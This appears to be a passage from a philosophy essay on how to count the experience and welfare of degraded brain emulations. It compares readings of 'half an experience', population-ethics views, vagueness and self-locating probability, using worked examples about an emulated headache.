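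By contrast, a person with a damaged visual cortex definitely hears and definitely doesn't see, because their brain still forms an overall pattern that lacks visual information.

Mogensen considers holism plausible but controversial. It would explain why a person's sights, sounds and pains at a given moment seem to belong to a single experience, and Chalmers accepts it, with some reservations. Lamme's theory, on which activity in the visual areas can be conscious by itself, is one good reason to reject holism, but it also counts against Chalmers's premise about introspection. Mogensen allows that there may be a reason to reject holism that doesn't undermine that premise.

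### When the form changes and the material doesn't

Mogensen designed his account for a series in which the material changes and the overall pattern stays the same. In a degradation series, the pattern changes while the emulation keeps running on the same chips. So if the emulation counts as the right sort of thing at the start, its material never becomes a borderline case.

More importantly, his reason for denying that Joe has a paler experience is that Joe's pattern of activity stays the same. That reason doesn't apply to a coarser emulation, whose pattern is different. The emulation is more like a bronze statue worn down by weather than one that turns to gold. The statue loses the curls of its beard first, then its expression, but for a long time it is still definitely a statue, with less and less detail. It becomes unclear whether the lump is a statue only near the end.

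The sentence about the socks changes in the same way. Merging clusters is like shortening it to say that Teru's socks are yellow, and then that Teru is wearing socks. Each version is perfectly clear but contains less information than the one before. Noise is more like misprints. A reader can correct a few wrong letters because English is redundant, so the meaning survives until there are too many errors. But a single misprint could also change "socks" to "rocks", and the sentence would then clearly describe something else.

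Holism doesn't restore the indeterminacy. If a designer ruins the auditory regions of Dave's emulation, those regions stop contributing information to the overall pattern. On Mogensen's own account, the emulation then resembles the person with a damaged visual cortex more than it resembles Joe, so it definitely sees but definitely doesn't hear.

His account fits best where a change leaves the pattern intact but makes it doubtful whether the emulation still implements it. With unreliable hardware, for example, there may be no exact error rate at which a computer stops running Dave's program, and it may not have started running any other program. Over some range of error rates, it could then be indeterminate whether Dave's vivid experience is present, but definite that no duller one has replaced it. Merging clusters might have the same effect if their joint behavior stayed the same and it was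 vague how finely the emulation had to match the pattern.

Schwitzgebel's argument applies more easily here because it requires only that experience have a graded basis, and a degradation series reduces that basis step by step, whatever it is. The argument is compatible with experience fading before it becomes indeterminate. Dave's headache could dull to a twinge and his hearing disappear before it became unclear whether he had any experience left.

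Where the indeterminate stretch falls depends on what experience is based on. If experience depends on something that redundancy protects, such as reliable broadcasting, most of the indeterminate emulations will lie in or after the behavioral break, and few of them will talk fluently about a headache. If experience depends on a feature of the individual parts, the stretch could begin while the emulation still answers every question as Dave would.

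## Counting the experience in a degraded emulation

Suppose that Dave's headache makes his evening at the game worth −10 to him, on a scale where 0 is neither good nor bad. If an emulation partway through the series has half of his experience, its evening may or may not be worth −5, depending on what has been halved.

### Five meanings of one half

| What is 0.5 | What this means for the headache | When −10 becomes −5 |
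|---|---|---|
| Intensity | The throb feels half as strong | If the badness of a pain is proportional to its intensity |
| Extent | Half the parts of the experience are missing | If each part contributed equally to the −10 |
| Amount | The throb feels the same, but there is half a stream of it | If value is proportional to amount and adds up across subjects |
| Degree of truth | Half the acceptable ways of drawing the line count the headache as present | Only with a further principle about how to act in unclear cases |
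| Probability | The headache is wholly there or wholly absent, and we are 50% confident that it is there | As an expected value, never as the actual value |

Andrew Lee (2020), in *Does sentience come in degrees?*, recommends this separation. He prefers to talk about the intensity, duration or complexity of an experience rather than a "degree of sentience", because it isn't clear what a greater quantity of sentience would be. He also distinguishes vagueness from degree. "Tall" has both, but "scientist" is vague even though nobody is "more scientist" than anyone else.

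Halving a value makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, lists finding that zero among the unsolved problems of measuring welfare. It warns that the midpoint of one common survey scale is probably well above the point where people think a life stops being worth living. If the true zero in Dave's case is at −4 on our scale, his evening is only 6 points below it. An evening half as bad would be 3 points below it, at −7 rather than −5.

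Accounting for intensity requires a further assumption about how badness depends on it. If severe pain is disproportionately bad, so that badness grows with the square of intensity, a throb half as strong as one worth −10 is worth −2.5. The agenda also includes the question of whether "felt intensity" is a single dimension.

If degradation reduces the extent of the experience, the effect on welfare depends on which part is lost. Suppose the −10 consists of −13 for the headache and +3 for the pleasure of watching the game. An emulation that loses sight and hearing but keeps the headache is at −13, which is worse than before even though it experiences less. One that loses the headache but still enjoys the game is at +3.

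Amount is the easiest to multiply, because Bostrom explains it by comparing one sufferer with two. But this assumes that the welfare of different individuals adds up. Nebel (2023) asks whether it does in *The Sum of Well-Being*. Masses and lengths can be added, but a diamond's hardness and a piece of talc's seem to have no sum. If well-being is like hardness, two headaches may still be worse than one, but not because they contain twice as much of something.

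### Three degraded copies in place of one exact emulation

In this invented example, someone plans to run an exact emulation of Dave through his evening, which would have a value of −10, but runs three degraded copies instead because they are cheaper. All three come from the same stage of the series, shortly before the behavioral break, and each would have a value of −10 if its experience were at full strength.

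| Account | Value of each copy | Total | Our credence in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience stays constant until behavior changes | −10 | −30 | 0.5 |
| The amount has fallen to half | −5 | −15 | 0.3 |
| Experience vanished abruptly at an earlier step | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The expected total is 0.5 × (−30) + 0.3 × (−15) + 0.2 × 0 = −19.5, nearly twice as bad as running the exact emulation. The copies are better only if they have no experience. If the credences in the other two accounts stay in the same proportion, the credence in abrupt loss would have to rise from 20% to about 59% before the copies became the better choice.

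Researchers face a similar choice when they consider replacing adult zebrafish with larvae, a case Birch (2018) discusses in *Degrees of sentience?*. It seems reasonable to protect the larvae if they are sentient, and also to use them in place of adults. Birch argues that we can reconcile these reactions only with a framework that assigns degrees of protection. Such a framework can justify replacing one adult with one larva, but the case gets weaker as the number of larvae grows. With emulations, three copies that each have half a stream of experience are worse than one exact emulation, and the two choices are equally bad when each copy has a third of a stream.

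### Common errors

Noise in an emulation's parts does not by itself reduce the welfare at stake. People don't think human pain matters less because synapses are unreliable. Suppose each gate in the three copies gives the wrong output one time in four. If the copies use seven-way majority voting, which tolerates an error rate of up to about 0.271, the signal survives. About 65% of the lines are right in the steady state, enough for a large bundle to carry the signal reliably. If the reliability of the whole process fixes the amount of experience, the total is −30. Counting each copy as half a stream, because a gate's chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong is 0.5, would mistakenly give −15.

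Pauses can mislead in the same way. If a chance device stops the whole emulation on half of all time steps, the emulation runs at half speed. If its surroundings slow down with it, the game takes twice as long by the clock. Bostrom and Shulman take the subjective duration of an experience to be clock time multiplied by the speed of computation, so the game contains as much headache as before, although each hour of clock time contains half as much.

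Another error is to discount twice. If noise has dulled the throb to half its intensity, we might lower the value of each copy to −5. If someone then halves it again because the copies are "only half conscious", each copy counts for −2.5 and the total is −7.5. That is correct only if the copies have lost both intensity and amount, and each loss needs its own evidence. Someone could make a similar mistake with Bostrom and Shulman's list of factors that may affect the quantity of experience. The list includes both the robustness of the computation and the weight that some theories give an experience when someone reasons about which observer they are. If an experience gets a lower weight because its computation is less robust, discounting for both factors counts the same loss twice.

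It is also an error to treat a 50% chance that the copies have experience as if they had half the amount. The expected total is −15 in both cases, but with the 50% chance the actual total is either −30 or 0. Since all three copies run the same kind of program at the same stage, they presumably all have experience or all lack it, so running more of them doesn't average out the risk. Anyone especially concerned to avoid the worst outcomes will treat this gamble differently from a certain −15. Better evidence could also move the 50% toward 0 or 100%, but it wouldn't change the amount of experience in half a stream.

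Work on animals runs into the same confusion. In *Confidence Levels or Degrees of Sentience?*, Veit argues that longer lists of criteria should make us see animal sentience as having many dimensions. A crab that meets half the criteria on a list might then be an animal we are unsure about, or one that has some dimensions of sentience and lacks others, and we can't tell which from the score.

### Degrees of consciousness and the badness of a pain

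The Global Priorities Institute asks whether equally intense pains could differ in how bad they are because they differ in their degree of consciousness. One reason to doubt this is that a pain is bad for someone because of how it feels, and these pains feel equally intense.

This reason isn't decisive. If Bostrom is right that copying a brain in pain adds pain, a difference nobody can feel may affect the total amount of pain. But that difference doesn't matter to Dave in the usual way. If someone offered to halve the amount of his headache without changing how it feels, he would have no obvious reason of his own to accept, since it would throb just as much.

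So the answer depends on what "degree of consciousness" means. If it means amount in Bostrom's sense, it should scale the total. If it means how widely a system broadcasts the pain, or how much attention the pain gets, the comparison with two sufferers doesn't support scaling, so a defender of scaling would need another argument. Lee and Mankowitz argue in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others. Even if they are right, the more conscious creature's pain isn't necessarily worse.

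Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, defends the view that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, meaning something that can be better or worse off. He thinks any positive degree of consciousness would be enough, just as any positive amount of mass is enough for an object to have mass. He also favors the view that having more or less consciousness doesn't make something more or less of a welfare subject. A barely conscious emulation would then be as much a welfare subject as Dave, so its headache couldn't be discounted on the grounds that the emulation is only partly the sort of thing that can be harmed. This leaves open whether there is less of a headache to count.

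An essay on the website Reducing Suffering treats the whole question as a choice of values. According to the essay, physics determines what a system does, and we decide how much to care about it, partly by how naturally we can interpret the system as running a mind. Its illustrative, made-up numbers put a dog within a factor of 2 of a human, a chicken within 4 and an insect within 150. The essay also gives moral weight to particles that happen to mimic a brain for a moment, which Bostrom would count as a chance pattern rather than a computation.

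On this approach, an emulation could get a weight of 0.5 without containing half of anything. This avoids having to find the correct formula for amounts of experience. But if two people give the same emulation weights of 0.5 and 0.05, neither is mistaken about the emulation, and they could still disagree whatever they discovered about it. Anyone who believes that Dave's headache is a fact about Dave will find this hard to accept. The weight also already reflects everything we care about in the emulation, so multiplying it by a further discount for noise or dullness would again be discounting twice.

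### Total and average views

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of individuals exist. Total views add up everyone's welfare, while average views divide that sum by the number of individuals. The two kinds of view differ on how half the amount of experience compares with half the intensity.

If each of the three copies has a headache of half the intensity, there are three subjects at −5. If each instead has half the amount, and we count fractional subjects as fractions, there are 1.5 subjects at −10. Both totals are −15, so the two cases are equally bad on a total view, but the averages differ, at −15/3 = −5 and −15/1.5 = −10.

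When the copies are the only subjects, average welfare is −10 whether each copy has a whole stream of experience, half a stream or a hundredth of one, because reducing the amount of experience reduces total welfare and the number of subjects by the same factor. On an average view, the exact emulation and three copies at half the amount would therefore be equally bad, while on a total view the three copies would be worse by 5.

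Other people change the comparison. Add ten people, each at +5.

| What runs | Total for the emulations | Average for the emulations alone | Average with the ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact emulation | −10 | −10 | 3.64 |
| Three copies, experience unchanged | −30 | −10 | 1.54 |
| Three copies, half the amount | −15 | −10 | 3.04 |
| Three copies, half the intensity | −15 | −5 | 2.69 |

Half the intensity gives the better average when the copies are counted alone, but half the amount gives the better one when other subjects are included. The combined total is 50 − 15 = 35 in both cases, but it is divided among 13 subjects with half the intensity (an average of about 2.7) and among 11.5 with half the amount (about 3.0).

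Critics of average views have long objected to this sort of dependence. Whether it is good to have a child, for example, shouldn't depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) argue that a modified view, which averages within each generation and then adds up the averages, still makes the value of adding a life depend on other lives that seem irrelevant. In Dave's case, whether a smaller amount of pain is better or worse than a duller pain depends on the happiness of ten strangers, which seems just as irrelevant.

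An average view also needs a number to divide by. Bostrom suggests that if experiences come in fractions, perhaps subjects do too. Someone could instead say that each copy is one whole subject with half an experience. Half the amount of experience then gives an average of −5, the same as half the intensity, so the difference between the two cases disappears. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that integrated information theory avoids fractions because its mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects. They object that it does so by letting tiny structural differences drastically change that number.

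Even when no subject or pain is partial, the number of subjects can differ from the number of pains. Javier-Castellanos (2023), in *Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?*, imagines that Manuel and Jimena have equally bad migraines, and that Manuel will later split into two people. On one account of personal identity, two people already share his body. If so, a spare painkiller would seem to do more good in Manuel's body than in Jimena's, which is hard to believe. Javier-Castellanos argues against the reply that the two people share a single pain, so the pill would relieve no more pain in Manuel's body than in Jimena's. The same problem arises for any emulation that someone intends to copy later. If several people already share it, dividing by the number of people gives a different average from dividing by the number of pains.

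Emulations whose experience has become trivial are also hard to count. Lee describes a subject called Zero, who can only experience gray and has no desires, pleasures or pains. He argues that Zero is still a welfare subject, with a welfare level of zero, much as a photon has a charge of zero rather than no charge value. Some late emulation of Dave might be like Zero. Adding nine such emulations to one exact emulation leaves total welfare at −10 but raises average welfare from −10 to −1, although nobody is better off.

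Total views also need a rule for which minds to count. Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* asks whether we should count each subroutine of a program or only the whole program, and suggests that this is hard to settle because minds are fuzzy and nested. If subroutines counted separately, merging two of them could reduce the total pain without changing the whole emulation's experience. Counting only the whole emulation avoids this, but requires a separate assumption about which things have welfare.

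### Indeterminate cases

Suppose the three copies come from a stage where it is indeterminate whether they have Dave's experience, and they count as having it on half the acceptable ways of drawing the line. Each way of drawing the line treats the copies alike, so the total is −30 on half of the acceptable lines and 0 on the rest. It is therefore not definitely true that the total is −30 or that it is 0. It is definitely false that the total is −15, because no acceptable line gives that result. The total would be −15 if each copy instead had half the amount of Dave's experience.

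Even so, −15 might be a sensible guide to action. An epistemicist, who thinks there is a hidden fact about where experience ends, can treat the 0.5 as a probability and calculate an expected value. Bostrom notes that this view of vagueness is compatible with fractional amounts of experience. Every system would either have experience or lack it, and those that had it could have more or less. Someone who thinks there is no hidden fact needs a separate reason to weight outcomes by degrees of truth, because there is nothing to be uncertain about.

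We can make some choices without a weight. Running the copies through the headache is worse than running nothing on half the ways of drawing the line and makes no difference on the other half, so we shouldn't run them if we gain nothing by it. But the copies are worse than the exact emulation on the lines that make their total −30 and better on the lines that make it 0, so it is indeterminate which of those two choices is worse.

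A rule that permits any choice that isn't definitely worse than the alternative would let someone run a million indeterminate copies in agony to spare one exact emulation a headache, because the copies' total is 0 on half the ways of drawing the line, however many copies there are. If each copy is at −10, weighting by the degree of truth gives a total of −5 million, which seems closer to what a reasonable person would say. This is a reason to adopt the weighting as a policy, but not to think that each copy has half an experience.

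### The odds of being a given copy

The amount of experience might also affect which copy an emulation should expect to be. Suppose the exact emulation runs alongside the three copies, all with the same headache, and only the exact one will get relief in an hour. An emulation that knows this wonders whether it will get relief.

If the three degraded copies have full experience, there are four streams and the chance of being the exact emulation is 1/4. If the copies have none, whoever is having the headache must be the exact emulation. If each copy has half a stream, there are 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 streams, and the natural answer is 1/2.5, or 40%.

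Bostrom doesn't give this formula. He argues that the evidence an observation provides depends on how many experiences of each kind there are. Counting fractional experiences as fractions is a natural extension of this, but it is an extra assumption. One could instead hold that half a stream is as likely to be yours as a whole one, and then the chance is 1/4 again. Under Unification, identical experiences are one experience, so the question of which of the four streams is yours doesn't arise.

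The odds change differently if "one half" refers to the intensity of the copies' experience or to uncertainty about whether they have any. If the copies' headaches were half as intense, an emulation that felt a full throb would have to be the exact one. But a copy with a dulled headache might also judge that its head was throbbing, so an emulation could use this evidence only if it trusted its own introspection. If the emulation is uncertain whether the copies have experience, it should average over the possibilities instead of treating the uncertainty as half a stream.

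An emulation might get evidence about experience by learning which emulation it is. Suppose it starts with the credences in the worked example, 0.5 for constancy, 0.3 for half the amount and 0.2 for abrupt loss, and then learns that it is the exact emulation. The chance of this was 0.25 under constancy, 0.4 under half the amount and 1 under abrupt loss. Multiplying each credence by the matching chance gives 0.125, 0.12 and 0.2, which add up to 0.445. The credence in abrupt loss therefore rises from 20% to 0.2/0.445, or about 45%.

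That calculation assumes that having an experience at all isn't evidence for accounts on which there is more experience, but some philosophers think it is. On their method, the emulation first multiplies its credences by the number of streams, 4, 2.5 and 1, which lowers its credence in abrupt loss to about 7%. Learning that it is the exact emulation then only brings the figure back to 20%. Builes and Hare, in *Why Aren’t I Part of a Whale?*, assess a related argument, on which people's confidence in certain metaphysical views should depend on how massive they are, because which being someone is can be evidence about how many conscious beings there are.

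A degraded copy that learns it is a copy might conclude that abrupt loss is false, because its head hurts. An outside observer can't use this evidence, whatever the right method is, because the copies still talk like Dave and would say the same thing if they had no experience.
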